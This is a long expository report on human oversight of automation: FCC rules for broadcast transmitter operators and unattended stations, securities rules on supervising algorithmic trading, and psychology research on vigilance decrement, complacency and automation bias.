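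The FCC attached conditions to remote control. A station with a directional antenna or more than 10 kW needed an operator with the highest grade of licence, either at the transmitter or at the remote control point. It also had to submit an analysis of its logs for the previous year before it could switch to remote control. Directional stations then had to log antenna readings every half hour at the control point and once a day at the transmitter. The FCC saw no need for equipment that would switch off a transmitter when it strayed outside its limits. For overmodulation, though, the FCC already allowed stations in 1957 to install an automatic limiter instead of having someone monitor the level continuously.

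The FCC took longer to allow remote control of television transmitters. It allowed it for UHF stations in 1963, partly to help them compete, but refused it for VHF stations in 1967. VHF channels sat close to frequencies that safety services used, and the FCC feared that problems would go undetected. It also worried that a station might be off the air for a long time while an operator travelled to a distant transmitter. When it allowed remote control for VHF stations in 1971, it required the transmitter to shut down automatically if the operator stopped receiving its readings.

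The unions' prediction about the readings was largely right. In 1972 the FCC cut the required log entries from one every half hour to one every three hours, so an operator who relied only on those readings could miss a fault for almost three hours instead of almost half an hour. *Operating and Maintenance Logs for Broadcast and Broadcast Auxiliary Stations* (1983) abolished most of the FCC's logging requirements as part of its deregulation programme.

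### Who counted as an operator?

At first a broadcast operator needed a first-class radiotelephone licence, or "first phone". Its exam covered radio law, electronics and broadcasting practice. When the Second World War made first-class operators scarce, the FCC let holders of lower-grade licences do the routine work. It withdrew this permission in 1947, after radio operators had come home.

In 1953 the FCC relaxed the rule again at the broadcasters' request. Someone with a restricted permit, which required no exam, could now do the routine work at AM and FM stations of up to 10 kW without directional antennas. The station had to employ a first-class operator full-time to make repairs and instruct the others. The same order let these stations control their transmitters remotely, so the person in charge could be far from the transmitter and have passed no exam.

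By 1963 the FCC believed it was finding too many violations and that unqualified operators might be to blame. It began to require a third-class licence with a special endorsement for broadcasting, and the exam tested subjects such as meter readings and power limits. That year it also made stations with remote control inspect their transmitters five days a week. There is little sign that the FCC had first established how many violations were due to ignorance rather than inattention or bad equipment.

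The exam was inconvenient for people who lived far from an FCC office. In 1968 the FCC introduced a provisional certificate that let them work for a year before taking the exam. A first-class operator responsible for the station had to certify that they had been trained.

In 1972 the FCC let third-class operators run powerful stations and most directional antennas, but it required more of their supervisors and equipment in return. A station that used them had to appoint a chief operator, a first-class licence holder who supervised the others and reviewed the logs each day. It also had to post step-by-step instructions and a chart of the permitted limits. If a relay failed to switch the antenna to a new pattern, the station had to go off the air automatically.

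A station could avoid these extra requirements by putting someone with a first-class licence on duty. This made the licence valuable to disc jockeys, who could present a programme and serve as the legal operator at the same time. "Memorisation schools" taught people the answers to the exam. The FCC acknowledged in a 1976 review of the system that graduates of these schools held the same licence as competent technicians, so an employer could not tell from the licence who could repair a transmitter.

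Hallikainen (1991), in *The NAB Guide for Broadcast Station Chief Operators*, explains that the "operator" in FCC rules meant whoever was in charge of the transmitter at the time, such as a disc jockey. A disc jockey could supervise effectively for some faults. If a meter showed too much power and a chart on the wall gave the limit, switching off the transmitter would stop the interference. But the same person might not recognise a faulty antenna pattern, and would have records to play between readings, even though the station still had a licensed operator on paper.

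The disc jockey on duty as operator did not usually take the blame either. Hallikainen says the FCC normally sent violation notices and fines to the station's owner, even if the operator had been inattentive. The owner had to report the operator's name but remained responsible, so the disc jockey was not a "moral crumple zone" in Elish's sense.

### Did the exam make a difference?

In 1978 the FCC compared operators who had passed the third-class exam with those working on provisional certificates. According to *Regulatory History*, it found no more violations among the provisional holders than among those who had passed. The FCC cited this experience when it stopped issuing both credentials and let people with a restricted permit, which required no exam, run most radio stations.

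Provisional certificates lasted only a year, so their holders were probably less experienced on average. If the exam had taught something that prevented violations, provisional holders should have committed more of them. The result is therefore fairly strong evidence against the exam. However, *Regulatory History* gives no counts, and a difference could have been missed if inspectors found few violations in either group. Stations may also have given provisional holders easier work or closer supervision.

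Both groups had an operator on duty, so the finding doesn't show that operators were useless. A first-class operator had also vouched for the training of the provisional holders, and training at the station may have given them the competence that the exam was supposed to ensure. Testing whether having an operator mattered would have required a third group of stations with no operator, which section 318 still prohibited.

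The FCC soon dropped the remaining requirements. In 1979 it let restricted permit holders operate every kind of broadcast station, including television. A year later it found that the government was still issuing 53,000 third-class licences a year, although only 2% of the recipients needed one for the transmitter they intended to use. In 1981 it decided that even the chief operator needed only a restricted permit. It had concluded that no written exam was a good way to assess a maintenance technician, and it could not offer a practical one.

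To get a permit, an applicant now had to certify that they could legally work in the United States, could speak and hear, could keep a written log and knew the relevant rules. Hallikainen, who ran a company that made transmitter controls, called this "registration" rather than licensing. Section 318 still required a licensed operator, but the licence no longer showed that its holder knew how a transmitter worked.

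### Automatic transmission systems

While lowering the requirements for operators, the FCC was considering machines that could do most of their job. An automatic transmission system monitored the transmitter, corrected some faults and shut it down if the correction failed. Some broadcasters wanted permission to run these systems with nobody on duty. The FCC replied in 1976 that section 318 did not allow it.

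The FCC first proposed a system that would sound an alarm if power rose above 105% of the licensed level or fell below 90%, and shut the station down if nobody fixed the problem within three hours. Power above 110% or below 80% would also trigger a shutdown. The rules it adopted in 1977 were simpler and covered only FM stations and AM stations without directional antennas. The table shows the AM version.

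| What the system sensed | What it corrected | When it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Power above 105% of the licensed level | Reduced the power | If power was still too high after three minutes or three measurements |
| More than ten negative modulation peaks of 100% in a minute, or any positive peak of 125% | Reduced the modulation | If overmodulation lasted three minutes |
| The time of day, at stations with restricted hours or a change of power | Made the change on schedule | If the clock failed; the station then shut down or returned to manual control |
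| Loss of a required measurement, the alarm or the link to the operator | Nothing | After three minutes |

The last row addressed failed alarms, a problem Bainbridge would later raise. The system stopped if its own alarm failed, and it had to include a way to test the alarm and shutdown circuits. In return, stations could inspect the transmitter once a month instead of once a week.

The FCC replaced many of these detailed instructions in 1986 and let every type of broadcast station, including television stations and AM stations with directional antennas, use automatic systems. The system no longer had to follow a prescribed design, but it still had to correct or stop any interference-causing fault within three minutes. At ABC's request, the FCC did not require the system to adjust a directional antenna automatically. If the antenna went out of tolerance, the system could shut the station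 down instead.

The National Association of Broadcasters asked for 30 minutes instead of three, so that an operator would have time to fix the problem. The FCC refused, saying that the system was supposed to make the adjustment without an operator and that 30 minutes of interference was too long. The three-minute limit demanded much faster action than the FCC's logging rules had for stations without an automatic system, which had recently needed meter readings only once every three hours.

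Someone still had to start the transmitter by hand at the beginning of each broadcast period. This was meant to ensure that an operator was on duty, as section 318 still required. A manual start showed that somebody was there when the broadcast began, but not that they were still watching an hour later. A station that never went off the air would rarely have needed a manual start. The operator's one real remaining power was to switch off the transmitter, which had to be possible from the control point at all times.

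The FCC relied more heavily on the operator when a station used remote control without a fully automatic system. In 1984 it stopped requiring stations to shut the transmitter down immediately when the control link failed, and let them keep transmitting during repairs if everything else was working properly. In 1988 it explained that a portable telephone or pager could not replace an operator at a fixed control point. An alarm for possible interference had to go to that operator first, and the equipment had to switch the transmitter off if the operator did not respond within five minutes.

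### Unattended operation

In October 1992 Congress allowed the FCC to waive section 318 for broadcasters. The FCC's *Daily Digest* (1994) announced a proposal to do so. The FCC said that transmitters had become more stable, more reliable and easier to control automatically, and that a waiver would save resources for stations and the government. The FCC's *Daily Digest* (1995) reported that the agency had adopted the change on 2 October, and the new rules took effect on 1 December.

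A station could now operate its transmitter with no one assigned to watch it. It did not need permission or have to notify the FCC, and it did not need an automatic transmission system. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Transmission system operation* (2012) allows "highly stable equipment or automated monitoring". The owner therefore has to judge whether the equipment can be trusted, much as Griffin had wanted owners to judge their operators.

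The radio station WMRA quotes an FCC checklist under which a station can count as attended if automatic equipment contacts a designated person when something goes wrong. That person must be at a fixed location and able to switch the transmitter off, but need not look at a meter until the alarm goes off. This may be better supervision than the old kind, because the person has to respond to a signal, which people do fairly well, instead of watching a stable machine for hours.

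The FCC's *Unattended Operation of Radio and Television Broadcast Stations*, a later question-and-answer sheet, explains how quickly a station must act. The station must correct most malfunctions that could cause interference, or shut down, within three hours. It has three minutes if the fault threatens life or property, or is likely to disrupt other stations significantly. Faults with the three-minute limit include stray signals outside the station's channel and an antenna pattern substantially different from the authorised one. The station can stay on the air if it reduces its power enough within those three minutes to eliminate the excess radiation.

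Staff responsible for the transmitter must also be able to switch it off at all times or have another way to stop it within three minutes. For example, they could cut the link that carries the programme from the studio, if the transmitter is set to switch off when the link goes dead. At a fully automated station, the equipment can shut the transmitter down by itself, and nobody has to stay at a fixed control point.

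Unlike the old mandate, which specified who had to be present, the newer rules limit how long a fault may continue, whether or not anyone is watching. A time limit is easier to connect with harm to other stations, although the three hours allowed for interference that the FCC does not consider serious is generous. In 1986, the FCC insisted on a limit of three minutes for automatic systems.

The chief operator must still check the station log every week, and the log must record failures and repairs. Most stations no longer have to write down routine meter readings, but an AM station with a directional antenna must do so every three hours if it lacks an approved system for sampling the antenna currents. The FCC has kept the old routine where a faulty radiation pattern is hardest to detect. Unattended stations must also have a way to receive and pass on emergency warnings.

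The FCC did not compare interference or violations before and after the change in its 1994 and 1995 announcements or its later guidance, so these documents can't show whether removing the operator did any harm. A good study would compare similar stations that kept or dropped their operators, counting how often and for how long each interfered with other stations. Counting only official violations could mislead, because the FCC also removed many of the duties an operator could fail to perform.

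The Code of Federal Regulations' *Unattended station operation* still had the 1995 wording in February 2026. Section 318 of the U.S. Code's communications title, *Transmitting apparatus; operator's license*, was also still in force in August 2026. It requires a licensed operator for radio transmitters in general, and broadcasters can operate without one only because the FCC has waived the requirement.

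## Which human acts have securities rules required of automated traders?

Securities rules have at different times required a person to type each order, approve orders composed by a computer, watch a trading program while it trades, or register as the person responsible for it. Only the last two let the program trade without a person acting on each order.

### From program to exchange

A trading program uses prices and other data to determine what to buy or sell, when, at what price and in what quantity. It sends these instructions in an electronic message called an order. If the firm running the program is a member of the exchange, the order can go there directly. Otherwise it goes through a broker that is a member. The exchange's computer matches the order with someone else's and reports the trade to both sides.

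An automated order can reach the exchange without anyone seeing it, after software checks its price and size. Many trading firms run these checks on an internal server, so an order that fails one never leaves the firm, according to the *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator. A broker can also let a client's program use its connection to the exchange, an arrangement called direct electronic access. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) holds the broker responsible for those orders too and, in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), expects the broker to run its own checks, which the client can't change.

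### Typing the order

The best-known story about a manual-entry rule comes from Thomas Peterffy, the founder of Interactive Brokers. New Hampshire Public Radio (2012) dates it to 1987. Peterffy's engineers had wired a Nasdaq terminal to their own computer so that their program could trade without a typist. A Nasdaq official saw this, told Peterffy that all orders had to come through the keyboard, and gave him a week to comply. The engineers built a machine with rubber fingers that typed the program's orders on the keyboard.

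Peterffy tells the same story himself on Connecticut Public (2015). The two accounts agree, but both are NPR broadcasts and seem to rest on his memory, so they count as roughly one source. According to the SEC Historical Society's *Transformation & Regulation*, Nasdaq began executing small orders electronically in 1984, at first for 25 stocks, and became a fully automated market only after the crash of October 1987. It is therefore plausible that a program traded through a Nasdaq terminal in 1987, but this doesn't confirm that the typing machine existed.

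If the story is accurate, whether the rule failed depends on its purpose. Peterffy says the official complained about cutting wires as well as about the keyboard. The rule worked if it was meant to protect Nasdaq's equipment, because the engineers stopped tampering with the terminal, but it failed completely if it was meant to have a person look at each order.

Nasdaq also restricted automatic changes to quotations, the prices at which its dealers offered to buy and sell. Its "autoquote" policy banned programs that tracked the best prices in the market and kept adjusting a dealer's own quotation to stay slightly worse than them. The dealer would appear to offer trades while avoiding them, and the constant updates would use up network capacity. The policy allowed updates that began with a physical entry, even if the dealer's computer then forwarded them automatically. Nasdaq later allowed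 automatic updates that matched or improved on the best price, and dropped the ban as electronic quoting became normal.

### Sending program trades back to the floor

The New York Stock Exchange went further and at times closed its electronic order system to certain trades. Its Rule 80A covered program trading, which here means buying or selling a basket of stocks at once. The rule mainly targeted index arbitrage. When the price of a stock-index future diverges from the price of the stocks in the index, an arbitrageur buys the cheaper one and sells the other.

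Many people blamed program trades for spreading the crash of October 1987 from the futures market to the stock market. Keith and Grody report in *Electronic Automation at the New York Stock Exchange* that orders rose by a larger percentage during the crash than in any of the surges of the 1960s, but that the exchange's systems coped "with some creaks and groans". In 1988 an early version of Rule 80A barred program trades from the electronic system once the Dow Jones index had moved 50 points from its previous close. Traders could still send the orders to floor brokers, who handled them by hand. This manual step was meant to slow trading down, and nobody expected the brokers to judge whether a trade was wise.

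A second plunge, on 13 October 1989, renewed public anger at program trading. The exchange proposed making arbitrageurs trade in a "stabilizing manner" on volatile days, and most of the letters sent to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) opposed the proposal, according to WatersTechnology's *Proposed Curbs On Programs Meet Opposition*. The SEC approved it anyway in 1990. When the market had fallen far enough, an arbitrageur could sell a stock only after its price had ticked up. This rule, called the collar, restricted the trade itself and no longer depended on how the order arrived. Another provision, the "sidecar", temporarily diverted program trades.

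The 50-point trigger became stricter as share prices rose. According to a 1999 circular from Cboe, the Chicago options exchange, the New York exchange replaced it with a 2% trigger, which came to 180 points in early 1999. That implies a Dow of about 9,000, so a 50-point move was less than 0.6%, an ordinary day's movement. The same change abolished the sidecar.

In a notice in the Federal Register (2007), the exchange proposed to rescind the whole rule. It argued that collars had become a less meaningful way to deal with volatility than they were in the 1980s. By 2007, a trader could easily get similar exposure through futures, funds or other exchanges that the collar did not cover.

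### Approving an order with one keystroke

The clearest evidence about human approval comes from Rule 6.8A of the Chicago Board Options Exchange (CBOE, now Cboe), which the SEC approved in September 2000. The rule kept certain computer-generated orders out of the exchange's electronic routing system unless they involved "manual input". A person could meet this requirement by typing in the terms of an order, or by looking at an offer on the screen and selecting it.

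The Federal Register's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change* (2000) explains that the rule protected the exchange's market makers, the traders who continuously offer to buy and sell. An automatic system filled small orders at the current quotation and assigned a market maker to take the other side. Suppose a share's price jumps, making an option on the share worth $2.10, but the market maker's quotation still offers the option at $2.00. A fast program can buy the option before anyone updates the quotation. The market maker loses ten cents a share and has no chance to refuse the trade.

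Requiring a person to read a screen and press keys would slow the market makers' opponents and give the market makers more time to change their prices. The requirement had nothing to do with catching faulty programs. Computer-generated orders could still reach the trading floor by telephone or through a member firm's own network, and orders that improved the exchange's best price without trading immediately could even use the electronic system.

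Susquehanna, a trading firm that supported the rule, warned the SEC that traders could have someone press a single key to send each computer-generated order and then claim the order was manual. CBOE agreed that this could undermine the rule and said it could issue an interpretation if necessary.

Two months later, in a filing of November 2000, CBOE said it had learned that professional traders were already getting round similar bans at other exchanges by having a person press a key. It proposed to treat an order as electronic even if someone had added a step involving "minimal human intervention". CBOE preferred to decide case by case what counted as minimal, and offered to advise its members. If it banned only single keystrokes, it reasoned, traders would switch to two keystrokes or a touch of the screen.

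This is better evidence than the typing machine because an exchange, CBOE, reported the practice to its regulator at the time. CBOE had a commercial interest in stricter rules and gave no figure for how often traders did it, but Susquehanna had described the same loophole before the rule took effect. Unlike a rubber-stamping supervisor, the person pressing the key had not been asked to check the order, so they could do their job perfectly without reading it.

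These bans lasted only a few years. In 2003 the SEC approved a CBOE system that let market makers stream quotations electronically. Market makers could then update prices by computer, which probably removed much of the reason for slowing down their customers. CBOE moved to abolish its ban in January 2005 (Federal Register, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change*, 2005). A rival, the International Securities Exchange (ISE), had loosened its ban in August 2004 and now called the remaining restriction unnecessary, according to its filing in the Federal Register (2005). ISE's circular to members, *Elimination of Rule 717(f) (Electronic Orders)* (2005), announced that no restrictions on electronically generated orders remained.

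ESMA considers trading algorithmic if a computer chose the order's timing, price or quantity, even if a trader authorises each order. The firm must then follow the rules for algorithmic trading. A firm might argue that the trader's authorisation exempts it, because European law defines algorithmic trading partly by its "limited or no human intervention", but ESMA rejects this argument. ESMA's briefing is guidance for national regulators and doesn't bind them.

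### Watching the program

The European Union's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, in force since January 2018, allows programs to send orders without human approval but requires people to watch them. A firm must employ enough staff with the skills and technical knowledge to manage its trading systems. While the firm is sending orders, both the trader in charge of the program and an independent risk-control function must monitor its trading in real time. They must respond to problems in a timely manner, and exchanges and regulators must be able to reach them at all times.

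The independent monitor should have a chance of overruling the trader. ESMA says this person must not report to the trader or take part in the trading, and must have the powers and tools to challenge it. The head of a trading desk would not qualify, because they are not independent of the desk's traders. An IT department would not qualify either, because it might spot a fault but lacks the standing to challenge the trader about it. These requirements address authority, one of the six conditions for effective supervision, more directly than most operator mandates do.

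The regulation also says how soon a warning must appear. The firm's systems must generate a real-time alert within five seconds of the event that triggers it. If a faulty program sends 100 orders a second, it can send 500 before the latest permitted moment for the alert:

100 orders per second × 5 seconds = 500 orders

The person still has to notice the alert, work out what has gone wrong and act. The five-second limit covers only the delay before the warning, whereas broadcasting's three-minute limit applied to the fault itself. The regulation sets no specific time limit for the human response. The duty is therefore useful for a problem that builds up over minutes, such as a program slowly acquiring too many shares. For a burst of bad orders, the firm has to rely mainly on the automatic checks.

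### Registering the person responsible

American securities rules put more emphasis on identifying who is responsible. Rule 3110 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American brokerage firms, requires each firm to have a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance with the law. The firm must assign a registered supervisor to each type of business that requires registration. FINRA's 2015 guidance applied this duty to algorithmic trading, with suggestions on assessing risk, developing and testing software, running trading systems and keeping compliance staff in touch with developers.

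Since January 2017 FINRA has also required some people who create trading programs to register as securities traders and pass an exam. This covers anyone primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic strategy for shares and certain related securities, and anyone who supervises that work day to day. A junior programmer who writes code under a registered lead developer doesn't need to register. Software that only routes orders to an exchange doesn't count as a strategy.

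The exam covers trading and market rules. It may help a developer recognise that a strategy would manipulate prices, which was one of FINRA's concerns, but it doesn't test whether someone can find a software bug. Similarly, the broadcasting exams did not reliably show who could repair a transmitter. Registration also doesn't require the developer to be present when the program trades, but it does reach the person who understands the program best while there is still time to correct it.

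The American futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), considered a more demanding system. Its proposed Regulation AT, published in 2015 and revised in 2016, would have required certain trading firms to register, and it would have required testing, automatic risk controls and continuous monitoring by knowledgeable staff. Firms would also have had to make their source code available to the regulator, under the 2015 version without a subpoena. They objected strongly, partly because the code contained their most valuable secrets. The 2016 version added some protection for the code, but opposition continued.

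The CFTC withdrew Regulation AT in June 2020 and adopted three short principles for futures exchanges that December. An exchange must have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading. It must also apply its own risk controls to all electronic orders before they trade, and promptly tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. The CFTC argued that detailed requirements would go out of date as technology changed.

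The principles don't require anyone at a trading firm to watch the program, so they can't create a nominal supervisor there. They rely on the exchange, which can block an order in the time a person would need to read it. But an exchange can monitor only the trading on its own market. If a program builds up dangerous positions on three exchanges at once, the amount of trading on each may seem tolerable. Someone monitoring the whole firm could notice the total, which is a good reason to keep a human monitor even where the exchange has reliable automatic limits.

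### What regulators find in firms now

Regulators can check fairly easily whether a firm has appointed a monitor, but it's harder to tell whether that person understands the program. In August 2025 the FCA published a review of ten trading firms of different sizes. All ten had adequate checks on orders before they reached the market, and firms' self-assessments had improved since the FCA's previous review in 2018.

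Human oversight was less consistent. Compliance staff must have at least a general understanding of how their firm's programs work. Some had strong technical knowledge and challenged the developers before a program went live, but others knew too little to challenge much, and some also had a weak understanding of the automatic controls. Some firms had not clearly recorded who was responsible for those controls, and some lists of trading programs left out who was approved to operate them. Firms that bought programs didn't always understand how the suppliers had developed them.

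The FCA also found that at some firms a small number of staff dealt with a large volume of alerts about possible market abuse. Staff investigate these alerts after the trading, so this finding doesn't show that anyone would miss an urgent alert about a faulty program. The FCA asked two of the ten firms for attestations, which are formal undertakings to make improvements (*Information on algorithmic trading controls*, 2025). The sample was small, and the FCA reviewed documents and held meetings but didn't report any test of how quickly people noticed or stopped a fault.

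The FCA's review does not mention AI. ESMA (2026) covered it in its February briefing because firms were using AI more widely in trading. In one common arrangement, a machine-learning system predicts price movements and an older kind of program turns the predictions into orders, often with no human involvement. Delegated Regulation 2017/589 does not specifically address AI, ESMA notes, but ESMA applies the regulation's existing duty of understanding to it. A firm's programs should be explainable, and the firm must be able to explain how AI affects the programs' decisions.

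ESMA is particularly concerned about gradual change. A firm must retest a program after any material change, but when it keeps recalibrating the program, each adjustment may look too small to require a test. After enough adjustments, the program may behave quite differently from the one the compliance staff learned about. ESMA wants firms to manage this risk and suggests that they consider retesting when they retrain a machine-learning component.

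The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. AI used for algorithmic trading is not currently on the high-risk list, although the list is subject to annual review.

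## Why do people miss failures in automation they are watching?

Operator mandates are based on the assumption that a person assigned to watch a machine will usually notice when it fails. Psychologists began testing this assumption during the Second World War, after British airmen missed German submarines on their radar screens.

### The clock test

Airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched for the "blips" that indicated a U-boat below. They were well trained and had every reason to pay attention, but they missed more and more blips as a watch went on, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a research review written for designers of armoured vehicles. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

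Mackworth built an imitation of the task, which he described in *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). A pointer moved around a blank dial in small jumps, one each second. Twelve times in each half hour of a two-hour session, the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and the watcher had to press a key. Watchers missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour, about 26% in the second, and only slightly more after that. When Mackworth telephoned them partway through and asked them to do better, they recovered for a while.

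Psychologists call this fall in detection the vigilance decrement. Many later experiments also found it, usually with at least half the loss in the first 15 minutes and all of it within 20 to 35 minutes. Limiting each watch to one hour would therefore prevent little of it.

People are worse at detecting signals that are rare, brief or unpredictable. They also do worse when more uneventful readings go by each minute, even if the number of real signals stays the same. This is a problem for anyone supervising a reliable machine, which produces many normal readings and hardly any faults.

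Grier et al. (2003) cite studies in which people rated vigilance tasks as tedious and mentally demanding. These ratings count against an older explanation, that watchers have too little to do and become drowsy. If watching is demanding, a supervisor who looks idle may be working hard, and telling them to try harder may not help for long.

A watcher can miss a signal in two quite different ways. They may be unable to tell it from the background, or they may half-notice it and decide that it probably isn't worth reporting. Signal detection theory separates these by counting false alarms as well as correct detections. It measures a person's sensitivity, written d′, as

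d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. Suppose a watcher begins by detecting 90% of signals, with false alarms on 10% of normal readings. An hour later the figures are 75% and 3%. Sensitivity is about 2.56 both times, so the watcher can still tell a signal from a normal reading just as well but now wants stronger evidence before pressing the key.

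Much of the vigilance decrement in experiments is a growing reluctance to report signals, probably because people learn how rare they are. Sensitivity seems to fall mainly in very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals, a fast stream of events or a need to remember earlier readings. A clearer display should help with lost sensitivity, but it would help less when the watcher no longer expects a signal.

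People can detect signals at a steady rate and still monitor poorly. In experiments by the psychologist Jack Adams and his colleagues, people watched between 6 and 36 sources for hours, and their performance declined little or not at all, but they missed many signals throughout. *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, a commentary that draws on existing research, calls perfect vigilance fundamentally impossible. If so, no pilot could have kept the "constant lookout" that the judge demanded in *Brouse*, although a pilot might have kept a better lookout than the army pilot did.

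### Complacency and bias

Unlike Mackworth's watchers, who had no other work and no machine to help them, people who supervise automated systems often have other work, and the machine usually does its part correctly. Each difference creates another way to miss a failure.

People watching automation can miss failures through a vigilance decrement, automation complacency or automation bias. A pilot who stares at an engine gauge for an hour and overlooks a small change has suffered a vigilance decrement. Automation complacency is checking a reliable machine too little, as when a pilot stops looking at the gauge because the automatic monitor has always caught problems. Automation bias is using the machine's cue in place of one's own check, as when a pilot shuts down an engine because a warning light came on, without looking at the gauges that contradict it.

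Researchers call this last kind of bias an error of commission, because the person acts on a wrong cue. An error of omission is a failure to act because the machine gave no cue. Omission errors overlap heavily with complacency, and an observer may be unable to tell the two apart.

### The 1993 experiment

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, provided what they considered the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance. Their two experiments tested 40 people on a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. In the main comparison, participants steered with a joystick to keep a target centred and pumped fuel between tanks, while an automatic routine monitored the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. Participants were supposed to notice and fix any malfunction the routine missed.

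The routine caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in each ten-minute period (87.5%) in its reliable setting and nine (about 56%) in its unreliable setting. Some participants had the same setting throughout four 30-minute sessions, while for others it switched every ten minutes.

After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability detected about 33% of the malfunctions that the routine missed, compared with about 82% for people whose automation kept changing in reliability. When participants had only the gauges to watch, they detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference.

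That last result helps separate complacency from the vigilance decrement. The gauges were evidently easy to read, and two hours of watching them did not by itself ruin performance. People monitored poorly when other tasks competed for their attention and the automation always behaved the same way.

It is less clear that excessive trust was to blame. The constant conditions included the unreliable routine, which missed seven malfunctions every ten minutes and is unlikely to have inspired much confidence. Perhaps people settled into a fixed way of dividing their time and reconsidered it only when the automation changed.

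These failures were also far more frequent than in any airliner. Molloy and Parasuraman addressed this problem in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996) by having the automation fail only once. Participants were more likely to miss the failure if it came in the last ten minutes of a half-hour session than in the first ten. So the time spent watching did affect detection when failures were rare, and complacency and the vigilance decrement may add to each other in practice. A test with one failure is more realistic, but it yields only one hit or miss per person, so estimating a detection rate precisely takes many participants.

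### Missed events and false cues

The clearest measurements of automation bias come from a group led by the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flight task with several gauges to monitor. Half had an automated aid that alerted them when something needed attention. The researchers told them that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

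The automated aid failed to alert students to six events. Students with the aid missed 41% of these events, while students without it missed only 3%. Both groups had the same correct gauges, so the aid itself must have led students to neglect them. At six other points, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, and students wrongly followed it about 65% of the time.

Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, tested 25 airline pilots in a simplified simulator of a computerised cockpit. The automation sometimes failed to carry out an instruction, for example by not loading a new altitude correctly. The displays showed these failures, but the pilots missed about 55% of them.

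The simulator also displayed a false engine-fire message while the other engine instruments looked normal. All 21 pilots who responded to this event shut the engine down, although pilots had said in a questionnaire that such a message alone would not be enough. About two-thirds later remembered at least one other sign of fire that had never appeared.

This result is striking, but each pilot flew alone, and the experiment had no group flying without automation, so it can't show how many of the errors the automation caused. Shutting down an engine may also be a sensible precaution, because an airliner can fly on the other one and a real fire could destroy the plane. Failing to glance at the instruments first is harder to defend, and the false memories suggest that some pilots didn't realise they had skipped that step.

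Adding a second person doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the research, concluded that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals. Pilots' unions defend the two-person cockpit partly on the grounds that pilots check each other's work, but if both pilots rely on the same display to follow the flight, each may confirm the other's mistake.

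### Attention as the common cause

Parasuraman and Manzey argue that complacency and bias overlap because both depend on attention. In their account, when a machine has worked well and a person has other things to do, the person shifts attention from the raw information, such as the gauges, to tasks that seem to need it more. As long as the machine keeps working, this does no harm and frees time for other work, which encourages the person to check even less next time.

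A person monitoring a machine may eventually lose track of what it is doing, but nobody can see this from the results until the machine fails. The person misses faults that the machine doesn't signal and follows its wrong cues. An obvious failure can restore some caution, but that caution tends to fade after a long run of good results.

Attention can also fail when someone is looking in the right place. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) moved the automated gauges to the centre of the screen, where participants were already looking, but they still missed failures. In other experiments, some people looked up all the information they needed to reject a wrong recommendation, then accepted it anyway. They may have taken in little of what they read, or given the recommendation more weight than the information.

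This flexibility lets the account explain why better screen layouts sometimes help less than expected. But the account is hard to disprove if people can count as inattentive whether or not they look at the gauges. Eye tracking can test whether they look, but testing whether they take in the information is much harder.

Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that complacency occurs in experts as well as beginners and does not disappear with simple practice. They thought training and instructions could not prevent automation bias, though later sections cover experiments on particular kinds of training and accountability.

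### How often should a person check?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that most of these experiments hadn't shown complacency. Someone with several tasks who divides their attention perfectly will still sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure appears. A missed failure proves complacency only if the person was checking too rarely, so a researcher must first work out how often they should have checked.

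A simple rule gives the idea. A check is worth making when

p × s × L > c

Here p is the chance that the machine has failed, L is the loss if nobody catches the failure, s is the share of that loss that a check would avert, and c is the value of what the person gives up by checking, including whatever else they could have done with the time.

Suppose an undetected failure would cost £10,000, a check would avert half of that and each check takes £2 worth of time. If the machine fails once in 1,000 operations, a check is worth £5 on average:

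0.001 × 0.5 × £10,000 = £5

The person should check every time. If engineers improve the machine until it fails once in 10,000 operations, each check still costs £2 but averts an average loss of only 50 pence. Checking all 10,000 operations would cost £20,000 and avert £5,000 of losses, so a sensible supervisor would skip most of them. That supervisor would probably miss the failure when it came, but it would be unfair to call them complacent.

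With these costs, the break-even point is one failure in 2,500 operations. If the loss were £100 million, as it could easily be in an air crash, checking would be worthwhile even at one failure in 25 million. A pilot should therefore make almost any cheap check that might prevent a crash. However, the main drawback of checking is usually the attention it takes, and a pilot who spends too long checking the autopilot may miss another aircraft.

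s matters just as much. If a trading program can do all its damage before a person can react, s is close to zero and watching for that failure isn't worthwhile, however often it happens or however much it costs. If a rule still requires someone to watch, that supervisor is nominal even if they check exactly as often as they should.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies this kind of reasoning to a flight simulation with one automated task. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention and finds the one with the lowest penalty. The best strategy was the same whatever the automation's reliability. This doesn't necessarily contradict the formula, because a check can be worth making at both levels of reliability when failures are as common as they are in these experiments.

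When the researchers applied the model to earlier data, participants with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored worse, by the model's measure, than other participants. This supports the original claim of complacency better than a count of missed failures does. The result still depends on the penalties the model assigns to different errors. Participants may have weighed those errors differently, because a student in a laboratory loses nothing in a simulated crash but can see immediately when they are tracking a target badly.

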